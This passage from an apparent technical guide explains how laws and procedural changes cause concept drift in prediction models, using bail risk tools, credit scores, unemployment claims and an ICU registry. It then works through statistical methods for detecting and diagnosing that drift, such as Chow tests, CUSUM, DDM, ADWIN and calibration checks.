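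| Definition of the outcome | Claim length now includes an unpaid waiting week | 13 | 0.5 |
| Recording of an input | Claimants give their tenure from memory | 13 | 0.4 |
| People entering | Part-time workers become eligible | 13 | 0.4 |
| Services | Long-serving workers get retraining | 12 | 0.3 |

The behavioural example assumes that people search for work less urgently when their benefit will last longer, so each extra week of entitlement adds 0.2 weeks to a claim. Because entitlement now rises with tenure, this extra time raises the coefficient for tenure. If the law had given everyone ten more weeks, it would have added 2 to the intercept and left the coefficient unchanged.

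Counting a waiting week adds one week to every claim, so only the intercept changes. Other redefinitions can also change the slope coefficients. Suppose a court stops counting a missed hearing when the defendant turns up within a few days, and this removes a third of the missed hearings at every level of risk, even though defendants behave as before. The rate falls from 60% to 40% in one group and from 30% to 20% in another, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. The odds ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.67, so in a logistic regression the coefficient that separates the groups drops from 1.25 to 0.98.

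When claimants report their tenure from memory, some overstate it and others understate it. If these errors are random and have a quarter of the variance of true tenure, the fitted slope is divided by 1.25, falling from 0.5 to 0.4. The intercept rises to 13 because the line still passes through the average claimant, who has ten years of tenure and an expected 17 weeks. If the error is instead systematic, as when a new form counts earlier spells with the same employer and so adds two years to everybody's tenure, the slope stays at 0.5 and the intercept falls to 11.

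The newly eligible part-time workers have expected claims of 16 + 0.1 × years and make up a quarter of claimants at every level of tenure. Expected claims across all claimants are therefore 13 + 0.4 × years, the same formula that the faulty memories produced. An analyst who looked only at the refitted line could not tell whether the agency should go back to employers' records or add part-time status as an input. If the part-time workers had followed the old formula, their arrival would have been a harmless covariate shift.

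In the last row, retraining shortens claims by 0.2 weeks for each year of tenure. Services cause another problem when the model's predictions determine who receives them. If the agency sends everyone with a predicted claim of over 20 weeks on a course, and the course shortens their claims, the model will seem to have overestimated them, even though its predictions may have been right about what would have happened without the course. If the agency then lowers the predictions and stops offering the course to these people, their claims will lengthen again.

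### Bail reform and the Colorado tool

Bail reform involves several of these changes at once. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and many use a risk tool to help them. *Construction and Implementation of the CPAT-R* (Terranova, 2024) describes the usual design. A defendant gets points for risk factors such as criminal history and earlier missed hearings, and cut-points divide the total scores into categories.

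The points in a bail risk score come from the records of past defendants. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) argues that tools trained on older bail systems make "zombie predictions", because the training data cannot reflect the benefits of later reforms. If a court starts texting defendants their hearing dates, fewer will forget to come. A tool trained on earlier records will overstate the risk, and a judge who relies on it may jail people who would have turned up.

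The evidence includes the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, which estimates the risk that a released defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In May 2013, Colorado passed a law encouraging judges to rely less on money bail. The Denver figures come from *The Colorado Bail Book*, a guide for defence lawyers from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

| Defendants in the tool's top risk category | Missed a court date |
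|---|---|
| Projected by the tool | 49% |
| Observed in Denver, 2013 | 20% |
| Observed in Denver, 2014 | 23% |

The tool was severely miscalibrated, projecting more than twice the observed rate in both years. The reform may or may not have caused this.

There are reasons to doubt this. The first four months of 2013 came before the law, yet that year's rate was slightly lower than the rate for 2014, the first full year under it. More importantly, Denver already had far more people in the top category in 2012 than the tool's developers had projected. Denver's defendants may have had longer records, but staff there may also have scored the same facts more severely. If they did, the category would have contained many people of moderate risk before any reform.

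Differences in scoring could account for a good part of the gap, but they would have to be extreme to account for all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose that people who belonged in the top category missed court 49% of the time, and that people whom Denver had wrongly placed there missed it 15% of the time. If half the people in the category were misplaced, the overall rate would be 32%. For the rate to be 22%, about four in five would have to be misplaced. Denver may also have had a lower rate of missed hearings than the training counties at every score, for reasons unrelated to the law.

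Selection also affects the observed rate of missed hearings, because courts learn whether defendants return only if they release them. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, compare this to a bank not knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid. If judges used to release only the most reliable people in the top category and the reform led them to release more, the observed rate should have gone up. A fall would then have to come from something else, such as reminders or better supervision. If judges instead became better at choosing whom to detain, the rate among released defendants could fall without any change in anyone's risk.

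The most informative test would compare Denver's own rates for the top category before and after May 2013, using the same scoring and the same definition of a missed hearing. Even that would not be decisive. Moore and colleagues warn that crime rates and law enforcement are always changing for many reasons, so researchers can rarely credit or blame a single policy based on a before-and-after study.

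Colorado eventually re-examined the tool. Between January 2018 and June 2020, researchers tested the old version, built a revised one and piloted it, according to the National Institute of Corrections' *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study Final Report* (2020). The University of Northern Colorado's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* lists Denver among the seven pilot counties. Opponents objected that the revised tool also overestimated the risk of people whom courts released. If they were right, old training data cannot fully explain the overestimates, because the researchers developed the revised tool years after the law.

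Evidence on new offences is weaker still. The original Colorado tool projected that 42% of the top category would face a new charge. Moore and colleagues studied a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, using data on more than 15,000 felony defendants released over four years in the county that includes Albuquerque, New Mexico. Among those with the highest risk score and an additional flag for violence, 29% were charged with a new offence before trial and 7% with a new violent felony.

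The figure may be lower in New Mexico because the tools and defendants differ, and because prosecutors there could have people detained if they proved them dangerous, which removed some of the riskiest from the data. The lower figure therefore does not show that either tool was out of date. The study found that even among people with the highest score, most did not face a new charge. This would also be true if a perfectly calibrated tool gave them a risk of 29%, so the finding is relevant to whether a score justifies detention but does not show whether the coefficients have changed.

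Koepke and Robinson's mechanism is sound, but the Colorado figures do not establish that it caused the tool's large error in Denver. The projected 49% needed correcting for Denver whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for other counties. If the law was responsible, their projections are probably too high as well, but if Denver's scoring was responsible, they may be fine.

### Pandemic relief and credit scores

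Credit scoring is a clearer example of a law that changed the records. A credit score ranks borrowers by their risk of falling seriously behind on a debt, and missed payments are among its most important inputs. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, a US lender that let a borrower postpone payments had to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. The act also suspended payments on most federal student loans, and the companies handling them reported each suspended payment as if the borrower had made it.

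An invented example shows what this does to a model. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 100 run short of money and would normally miss a payment. Of these, 40% later default, compared with 4% of the other 900. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 get relief, so their files show no missed payment, but the relief only postpones their defaults.

| | Default rate, marked late | Default rate, marked current |
|---|---|---|
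| Before relief | 40% | 4% |
| During relief | 40% | 3.75% |
| After relief ends | 40% | 6.25% |

During relief, the 60 borrowers cannot be recorded as defaulting on the postponed debts, so the old prediction of 4% for people marked current looks almost exactly right. After relief ends, 24 of the 60 default, along with 36 of the other 900, so the true rate for people marked current is 60 out of 960, or 6.25%. The difference between the groups has changed by only about two percentage points, so most of the error is in the baseline. The model also ranks borrowers less well, because a late mark now identifies only 16 of the 76 eventual defaulters, down from 40.

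An analyst could have missed the problem in 2020 because the law affected both the input and the outcome. Lenders use the same reports to record missed payments and to measure default, so a check of predictions against outcomes would have compared one altered record with another. Some relief probably did prevent defaults by giving people time to find work, and to that extent the low default rates were genuine.

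Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but the government kept missed payments out of credit files for another year. They began to appear again in early 2025. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share of student debt reported as at least 90 days late rose from under 1% at the end of 2024 to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025. More than two million borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, which run up to about 850.

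Many of these people had been missing payments since late 2023, while their scores reflected a clean record. The scores fell suddenly because an input changed. A lender who took the fall as a sudden worsening of borrowers' finances would have dated the trouble more than a year too late.

The coefficients from before 2020 may still be wrong. Some borrowers fell behind in 2023 and 2024 after more than three years without a bill, and others may have lost track of who was collecting their loan. For these borrowers, a missed student-loan payment may be a weaker predictor of whether they will repay a car loan than it was in 2019. Data from the years of relief cannot show whether the old coefficients are right, because hardly anyone's file showed a late federal student loan then, and a regression cannot estimate the coefficient of an input that does not vary.

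## How can the change be detected?

When a law has an effective date, an analyst can split the records at that date and compare the two periods. Drift without a known start date is harder to find, because random variation can look like a change. Every method that detects pure concept drift needs outcomes, which may arrive a year after the predictions.

### A break on a known date

Suppose a law on retraining takes effect on 1 July, and the benefit agency has 100 finished claims from each side of that date. The standard comparison is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits the regression to the old claims, to the new claims, and to all 200 together. Each fit has a residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total of the squared gaps between predicted and actual weeks. Two separate formulas always fit at least as well as a single one, so the analyst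 needs to know whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (n − 2k)]

where n is the number of claims and k is the number of estimated weights, including the intercept.

Let tenure be the only input, so k = 2, and let the law change the correct formula from 12 + 0.5 × years to 12 + 0.3 × years. Tenure averages ten years in both periods, with a standard deviation of five, and the typical error is five weeks. The RSS is then about 2,450 in each period and 5,150 for all claims together, so

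F = (250 / 2) / (4,900 / 196) = 5.0

If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.04 only 5% of the time, so the analyst can conclude that the relation is different after 1 July.

Most of this evidence comes from the change in the average rather than in the slope. Claims became two weeks shorter for a worker with average tenure, which accounts for 200 of the 250 in the numerator. A test of the slope alone gives F = 2.0, well below its threshold of 3.9. So 200 claims can be enough to detect a change but too few to show that the coefficient for tenure changed.

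The threshold of 3.04 is valid only if the analyst chose the date before looking at the outcomes and the errors have the same variance in both periods. Lubik and Surico criticised the equal-variance assumption for its use in tests of the Lucas critique. If claimants reacted to the law before it took effect, some claims from June already follow the new relation, which makes the two periods look more alike than they are.

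### A break on an unknown date

An analyst who doesn't know the date of the change could calculate F for every possible date and take the highest value. But the highest of many values will often exceed 3.04 by chance. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993. With two weights, and with break dates in the first and last 15% of the data ruled out, the threshold is about 5.9. If the F of 5.0 on 1 July were the highest value, it would fall below this threshold, so the claims would establish a break only if the analyst already knew the date.

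Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for detecting several breaks in 1998. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the lowest total RSS, then tests whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would explain. The analyst has to set a minimum length for a regime, so the method will miss a shorter one.

These tests suit a single study of past records. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses only that month's cases, an agency that repeats an ordinary test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who checks every day will almost certainly get a false alarm within the year, even if the model is stable.

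### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a better tool for continuous monitoring. It adds up small deviations until their total is too large to ignore. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the usual formula:

U_t = max(0, U_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − K)

Here x_t is the latest measurement and μ₀ is its normal average. K is half the smallest shift that the user wants to detect quickly. The chart signals when U exceeds a limit H.

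Suppose that for each batch of 100 finished claims, the agency calculates the average predicted weeks minus the average actual weeks. The normal value is 0. The agency wants to catch an overestimate of one week, so it sets K = 0.5. It also sets H = 2.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate (weeks) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

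The alarm comes at the sixth batch. With H = 1, it would come at the fourth, but false alarms would be more frequent.

In machine learning, the same method is usually called the Page-Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues note that quality engineers fix μ₀ in advance, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly set it to the average of all observations so far, including the latest. A slow drift then moves the baseline too, which delays the alarm.

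Unlike a CUSUM chart, Farran guarantees a limit on the total risk of a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. The method works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of money, that new predictions and outcomes will relate differently from past ones. If nothing changes, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units, the level that triggers an alarm, is at most 5%. In 10,000 simulated streams of cases, the false-alarm rate was 3.8% and the average detection delay after an abrupt change was 77 cases. The delay was 1,919 cases when the change began in one region of the input space and spread in stages. The guarantee assumes that cases are independent and stable before the change, which a seasonal labour market would violate.

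### DDM and ADWIN

Two of the best-known detectors in machine learning monitor only whether each prediction was right, recording 0 if it was and 1 if it wasn't. A model that gives probabilities therefore needs a cut-off to convert them into predictions. For example, the agency could count any probability above 50% as a prediction that the claimant will exhaust the benefit.

João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After each case, DDM updates the error rate p over all i cases so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm at p_min + 3s_min. After an alarm, DDM restarts the count.

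Suppose the error rate was 20% over the first 1,000 cases, so s is 1.26 percentage points and the alarm level is 23.8%. If 30% of new predictions are wrong from then on, the warning comes after about 150 more cases and the alarm after about 360, ignoring random variation. After 10,000 stable cases instead of 1,000, the alarm takes about 880 cases, because the old cases dilute the new ones. Lowering the multiple from 3 to 2 moves the alarm up to the time of the warning but causes more false alarms. False alarms are already a risk because p_min comes from the model's best point in the record, which may be partly due to chance, so a return to normal can look like a deterioration.

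Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, discards old cases when they no longer resemble new ones. It keeps a window of recent mistakes and tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Here n is the number of cases in the window, and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the user will accept. (The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) gives a stricter rule that requires a difference of 2ε.)

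With 500 cases in each part and δ = 0.002, the error rates must differ by 17 percentage points for a change to be detected. With 5,000 in each part, 5.8 points are enough. Changing δ has less effect. With 500 cases, raising it to 0.05 reduces the required difference only from 17 points to 15. Farran adds that δ limits false alarms only within a single window, so their total number can still grow as the stream continues.

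In calibration runs by Dasari, ADWIN gave no false alarms at δ = 0.002 but occasionally missed an abrupt change at 0.001. It also missed gradual drift in all 27 configurations of one experiment, partly because the model was learning from every new case, which kept its error rate steady. On the fraud data, where only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, ADWIN's false alarms used up the entire retraining budget in 51 of 54 configurations before the point where the experimenter expected a shift.

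### How well do detectors work on real data?

Nobody knows exactly when most real data drifted, so false alarms are hard to count. To avoid this problem, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then added a change at a random point (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, and tuned each detector on the other six datasets. They counted an alarm as correct if it came during the change or within a set number of cases after it, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

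The table gives results for a gradual case of pure concept drift, in which one class of outcome received the label of another while the inputs stayed the same.

| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 5% | 27% |
| DDM | 6% | 78% |
| GMA (a moving average of errors) | 8% | 100% |
| SEED | 23% | 59% |
| STEPD | 23% | 54% |
| ABCD, applied to inputs only | 0% | 0% |

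GMA caught every change because it raised alarms so often. Even with SEED and STEPD, the most accurate detectors overall, about three in four alarms were false. An agency that refitted its model after every alarm would mostly be reacting to noise.

Shuffling may also make the task too easy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors on real streams in random order and in their original order. On the shuffled streams, the best method detected 90% to 98% of changes caused by an artificial corruption of the data. Its median delay on one stream was about 120 cases, compared with about 230 for a rival method. But on two of the streams in their original order, the same alarm thresholds gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Thresholds high enough to prevent these false alarms left almost no ability to detect the corruption. Real streams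 already contain drift and runs of similar cases, so a detector tuned on shuffled records may be useless in practice.

Results on simulated data vary just as much. Farran and Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, both tested detectors at their default settings:

| Detector | False alarms (Farran) | Average delay (Farran) | False alarms (Oda) | Range of delays (Oda) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 18% | 56–5,320 cases |
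| DDM | 9.2% | 405 cases | 65% | 21–660 cases |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | – | 13% | 90–690 cases |

(Farran's delays are for an abrupt change. Page-Hinkley has none here because it almost always gave a false alarm before the change.)

Oda's streams were stable for 10,000 cases and Farran's for only 2,500, which may help to explain why ADWIN and DDM gave more false alarms in Oda's test. Page-Hinkley gave more in Farran's, probably because Farran fed it the sizes of numerical errors while Oda fed it zeros and ones, and a limit that suits one scale can be unsuitable for another. Franck and colleagues observe that quality engineers often set K and H as multiples of the normal standard deviation, a practice that the literature on concept drift hardly discusses.

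How often a detector raises false alarms also depends on the model it monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on the mistakes that different classifiers made on the same simulated stream. The average gap between false alarms was 238,456 cases with one classifier and 1,408 with another. Across 16 real and simulated datasets, ADWIN was among the fastest detectors but prone to false alarms, while DDM was slower and raised fewer. No detector was best on every measure, so published rankings are a poor substitute for testing a detector on the agency's own past data.

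### Monitoring calibration instead of mistakes

A model's error rate can rise when there is no concept drift, and concept drift can make it fall. In the first section's table, the model predicted 20% for short tenure and 50% for long tenure. Neither is above 50%, so the model never predicts exhaustion, and its error rate equals the base rate of exhaustion, 35%.

The plant closure raised the share with long tenure to 80%, which increases the error rate to 44% even though both predicted probabilities are still correct. When employers' preferences changed, the true rate for long tenure fell to 30%. This lowers the error rate to 25% but makes the model's probabilities less accurate. Iovine and colleagues argue that only a rise in errors should trigger an alarm, but that would be a mistake for a bail or benefit model whose users act on the probabilities.

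The calibration intercept and slope avoid this problem. Each quarter, the analyst takes the cases with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression with the model's own prediction as the only input:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

The estimate of b is the calibration slope. To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a alone. After the plant closure, the intercept would stay at 0 and the slope at 1, apart from random variation. After the change in employers' preferences, the intercept would be −0.53 and the slope 0.39.

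Franck and colleagues detect change with a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running sum. The user chooses a change worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds. Each new outcome raises or lowers the sum according to how much better or worse the doubled odds would have predicted it than the model's own odds. For example, doubling the odds turns a prediction of 30% into 46%. If the outcome occurs, the sum rises by ln(0.46/0.30) = 0.43, and if not, it falls by 0.26. The sum never goes below zero. Separate charts detect halved odds and predictions that are too extreme or too moderate.

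In simulations by Franck and colleagues that monitored one case at a time, a well-calibrated model gave a false alarm after about 230 cases on average. The alarm came after 37 cases when the true odds were double the predicted ones, and after 28 when the slope fell to 0.5. Most agencies would wait longer, because the researchers allowed frequent false alarms to save computing time, and a stricter limit on false alarms delays detection.

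Smaller errors take many more cases to detect. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), a test that compares observed and expected outcomes in ten risk groups detected a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. The test needs only four running totals per group, so a hospital can update it without reopening old records. But it covers the whole period since the model went into use, and years of good predictions can hide a recent fault. The suggested remedy is to restart the totals every month or quarter, but false alarms then build up, as with other repeated tests.

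### How long does detection take?

Suppose 10% of defendants used to miss a hearing, and a change in procedure raises the rate to 13%. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of known outcomes this requires is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.13 × 0.87)) / (0.13 − 0.10)]² ≈ 840

At 100 cases a month, the court needs 8.4 months to collect the 840 cases. If each outcome takes a year to become known, the last one will be known about 20 months after the change. By then, the court will have used the faulty model in about 2,000 cases.

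This calculation assumes that the old rate of 10% is known exactly. If the court has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 1,770 cases from each period. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11.5% requires about 3,260 outcomes, which means a wait of nearly four years. If the rise from 10% to 13% affects only a fifth of defendants, the court gets 20 relevant cases a month and has to wait four and a half years.

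Better statistics cannot remove the delay before outcomes are known. When Oda held back the outcomes in a simulated stream by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, the time to detect concept drift rose from 1,300 cases to 2,300 and then 3,300.

The benefit agency can shorten the wait by using an early outcome that it observes for every claimant, such as whether they are still on benefit after 13 weeks. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, recommends planning for such partial or substitute outcomes so that calibration checks need not wait. The early outcome has to remain a good guide to the final one, however, and the same law could change that link. Analysing only the claims that have already finished would be a serious error, because short claims finish first. In September, every finished claim from July is a short one, whatever effect the law has had on claim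 length.

### What can inputs show without outcomes?

When employers became keener on experienced workers, half of new claimants still had long tenure. The agency's records on the day of each claim would look the same as before, because the change affects only what happens later. The same distribution of inputs, P(X), is compatible with any exhaustion rate among long-tenure claimants, whether 50%, 30% or another value, so no method can distinguish these rates using the inputs alone, however much data it uses.

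Analysing the model's output doesn't help either. A fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs, so the distribution of its predictions is also unchanged. So are feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the inputs. In a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution for tenure is its coefficient times the difference between a person's tenure and the average. With a coefficient of 0.5 and an average of ten years, 12 years of tenure contributes one extra week, even after the correct coefficient has fallen to 0.3.

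Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, illustrates the limit of monitoring without outcome data with an example in which two inputs swap their effects on the outcome. The distributions of the inputs and the outcome stay the same, and so do the old model's feature attributions. A second model fitted to the new outcomes would have different attributions, but an analyst who has those outcomes could use them to check the old model's predictions directly.

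In the test by Cerqueira and colleagues, the input-only version of ABCD detected nearly all of the abrupt changes that scrambled the inputs, but none of the changes in labels. In Oda's test, a detector that used only inputs missed every pure concept change.

Input monitoring can still catch a new form that adds two years to everyone's tenure, a field that staff have stopped filling in, or claimants far outside the range of the training data. It is fast because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Tracking attributions, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction, can make it more sensitive. In one of Mougan Navarro's simulations, the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on each input found no change in 50,000 cases, but the inputs' attributions had clearly changed. A detected change is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that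 the predictions have become worse.

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy or the new base rate without outcomes, but they all have to assume what kind of shift has occurred. One assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and reweights the old error rates by the new mix of inputs. For the plant closure, this gives an error rate of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 44%, which is correct. For the change in employers' preferences, it gives 35%, but the true error rate is 25%.

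Another approach is to assume that the mix of inputs within each outcome, P(X|Y), is unchanged. In the training data, 71.4% of people who exhausted their benefit had long tenure, compared with 38.5% of the others. If 55% of new claimants have long tenure, the share who will exhaust their benefit must be about (55 − 38.5) / (71.4 − 38.5) = 50%. This was correct for the recession in the first section's table. The same calculation gives 35% when employers' preferences change (the true rate is 25%) and an impossible 126% when the plant closes (the true rate is 44%).

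An impossible estimate of the base rate reveals that the method's assumption is false, but a wrong estimate of 35% looks plausible. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six methods for estimating base rates under several kinds of shift, and none worked well under every kind. Choosing a method therefore requires knowing what caused the shift, which can't be determined from the inputs.

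### A register of legal and procedural changes

Much of that knowledge is available before any outcome is observed. An agency can keep a register of new laws, forms, eligibility rules, services and definitions, with the date of each change and the offices it affects. When an entry affects an input or the outcome, the agency reviews the model on the date the change takes effect, or earlier if the law is announced in advance. In the court example, a statistical alarm would probably take around 20 months to detect the change, while a register would prompt a review on the first day.

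In *Validation is not enough*, a model's deterioration was more consistently associated with signals about how staff worked than with changes in the patient population, which is some evidence that changes in working practice deserve attention. Okunola reports in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European authorities urge continued monitoring of medical models but do not specify how to detect a decline.

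A register cannot show whether a change affected the coefficients, and it omits whatever nobody thought to record. Gradual changes in employers' preferences, local labour market conditions or caseworkers' habits have no effective date. CUSUM charts and calibration checks are better suited to detecting these. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model for US veterans, recommends regular audits even though the model had drifted relatively little between 2016 and 2019.

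The register also makes the later statistical test more powerful. If 1 July was recorded in advance, the analyst can compare the F of 5.0 from the retraining example with a threshold of 3.04 rather than 5.9, and can act on the result. This advantage shrinks if the agency tests every entry. With 12 tests a year, keeping the total risk of a false alarm near 5% requires a significance level of about 0.4% for each test, which raises the threshold to 5.6, above the F of 5.0. The agency should therefore save formal tests for the few changes it has good reason to expect will matter.

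## Which coefficients changed, and why?

A statistical test can show that the benefit agency's formula stopped fitting on 1 July, but the right fix depends on the cause. Faulty memories of tenure and the arrival of part-time workers each produced the same formula, 13 + 0.4 × years. Taking tenure from employers' records would fix the first problem, but the second requires adding part-time status as an input and giving part-time workers their own slope for tenure. If the agency just refits the model after part-time workers arrive, the model will predict 21 weeks for anyone with 20 years of tenure, when a full-time worker can expect 22 and a part-time worker 18.

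| Cause | Remedy | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| People record an input differently | Correct the data | A sample of records disagrees with an independent source |
| Everyone's odds change by the same factor | New intercept | The error in the log-odds is the same in every group |
| The effect of an input changes | New coefficients | The coefficient still differs between periods when the model includes the other likely causes |
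| An omitted factor changes | New input | The difference between periods disappears when the model includes the factor |
| The model's own decisions change the outcomes | Estimate the outcome without the decision | Predictions are still right for people whom the decisions did not affect |

Most of this evidence has to come from outside the model's records. Statistical methods can narrow the search by showing which coefficients changed and how much the change reduced accuracy.

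### Testing each coefficient

An analyst can fit one regression to both periods and let the coefficients differ between them:

weeks = a + b × years + c × after + d × (after × years)

The variable "after" is 1 for claims from 1 July onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The slope for tenure is b in the old period and b + d in the new one, so d is the change in slope. Statisticians call the last term a period-by-input interaction. If the analyst measures tenure from its average of ten years, c is the change in expected weeks for a claimant with average tenure.

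In the retraining example, c is −2 and d is −0.2. The 100 claims from each period were too few to detect the change in slope. The agency would need about 390 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it.

When a model has several inputs, one regression should include all of them and their interactions. If the analyst tests tenure alone, its coefficient may appear to change because tenure has become more closely related to age, as the omitted-variable formula implies. Testing 48 inputs at the 5% level would give 2.4 false alarms on average if no coefficient had changed.

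### The Silesian intensive-care registry

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) applied interaction tests to 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland. The admissions ran from September 2010 to January 2020, and 43.4% ended in death in the unit. The registry kept the same definitions throughout, so a change in recording is a less likely explanation for any drift.

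The researchers sorted the admissions by date into five periods of equal size. For each of 48 patient characteristics, they tested whether a logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each period fitted better than one with a single coefficient. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

When the researchers tested the 48 characteristics one at a time, the coefficients for 22 had changed. Some of these changes probably had little to do with the characteristic itself. High blood pressure was associated with a lower risk of death in the first period (an odds ratio of 0.85) and a higher risk afterwards. The share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, so the diagnosis probably came to describe a less select group. The odds ratio for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46, but more of the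 patients were coming from a specialist cancer unit, and the change was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between units.

In a single model with 37 characteristics, 15 coefficients differed between periods. Some of these, such as the coefficient for multi-organ failure, had looked stable in the separate tests.

The model as a whole still predicted well in later periods. For each period from the second to the fifth, Liberski and colleagues fitted the model to the earlier periods and tested it on that one. The table compares its AUC with that of a model fitted to all five periods, which had an advantage because its training data included the test cases.

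| Period tested | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, fitted to earlier periods only | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.781 | 0.795 |
| AUC, fitted to all periods | 0.767 | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.799 |

The calibration slope was between 0.99 and 1.19, where 1 is ideal. The main error was in the overall level of risk. In the last period, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. The calibration intercept was −0.204, so the odds of death were about 18% lower than predicted. A new intercept would correct most of this error.

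Liberski and colleagues suggest that the contrast arose because the coefficients moved in partly offsetting directions. Suppose a model has two independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and the same variance, and their correct coefficients change from 1 and 1 to 1.3 and 0.7. The calibration slope stays at about 1 because the increase in one coefficient offsets the decrease in the other. But for a patient with a value of 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, the old score is 0 and the correct one is 0.6, so the true odds are 82% higher than predicted. The overall slope can therefore be good even when there are large errors for particular kinds of patient. Liberski and colleagues do not report calibration for such groups.

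Another limit is that the number of units contributing patients fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last, and the model with 37 characteristics did not adjust for this. Only six characteristics changed significantly in all three analyses: the separate tests, the joint model and the tests that allowed for differences between units. The registry also had no consistent score for how ill patients were, so severity may be an omitted factor behind some of the changes.

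The lower death rate in the last period depends on how the researchers treated 756 of the 5,069 admissions, which had an outcome code whose meaning they could not confirm. They counted these patients as survivors, which is probably right because the other fields pointed to survival. But if these records did not belong in the data, the death rate would be 47.6% instead of 40.5%, and the overprediction might disappear.

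### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A significant interaction is evidence that a coefficient changed, but it doesn't measure how much the change reduced accuracy. The method that Cai and colleagues used in the missing-education experiment estimates this by splitting a loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed P(Y|X).

Suppose the share of claimants with long tenure rises from 25% to 75%. The model's average error was 3 weeks for claimants with short tenure and 5 weeks for those with long tenure, but a new law raises the error for long tenure to 7 weeks. The overall average error rises from 3.5 weeks to 6. To separate the effect of the law from the effect of the changing mix of claimants, the analyst uses a hypothetical mix made up of the kinds of claimants common in both periods, which here is half short tenure and half long tenure.

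| Mix of claimants | Average error, old relation | Average error, new relation |
|---|---|---|
| Old (25% long tenure) | 3.5 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| Shared (50%) | 4.0 weeks | 5.0 weeks |
| New (75%) | 4.5 weeks | 6.0 weeks |

Moving from the old mix to the shared mix under the old relation adds 0.5 weeks. Switching to the new relation adds 1 week, and then moving to the new mix adds another week. So the change in P(Y|X) accounts for 1 of the 2.5 weeks, and the change in inputs accounts for the other 1.5.

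The split depends on which mix is used. The change in P(Y|X) would account for 0.5 weeks with the old mix and 1.5 weeks with the new one. Cai and colleagues tried several definitions of the shared mix and found that their conclusions hardly changed, but an agency with a large shift in inputs should check whether its own conclusions also hold.

With many inputs, the analyst can't list every kind of claimant, and instead trains a classifier to estimate from the inputs how likely a case is to be old or new. The analyst then weights each old case by its estimated probability of being new, and each new case by its estimated probability of being old, so cases that could have come from either period count most. These weights assume equal numbers of old and new cases, and need an adjustment otherwise. The method needs some outcomes from the new period, but fewer than training a new model would.

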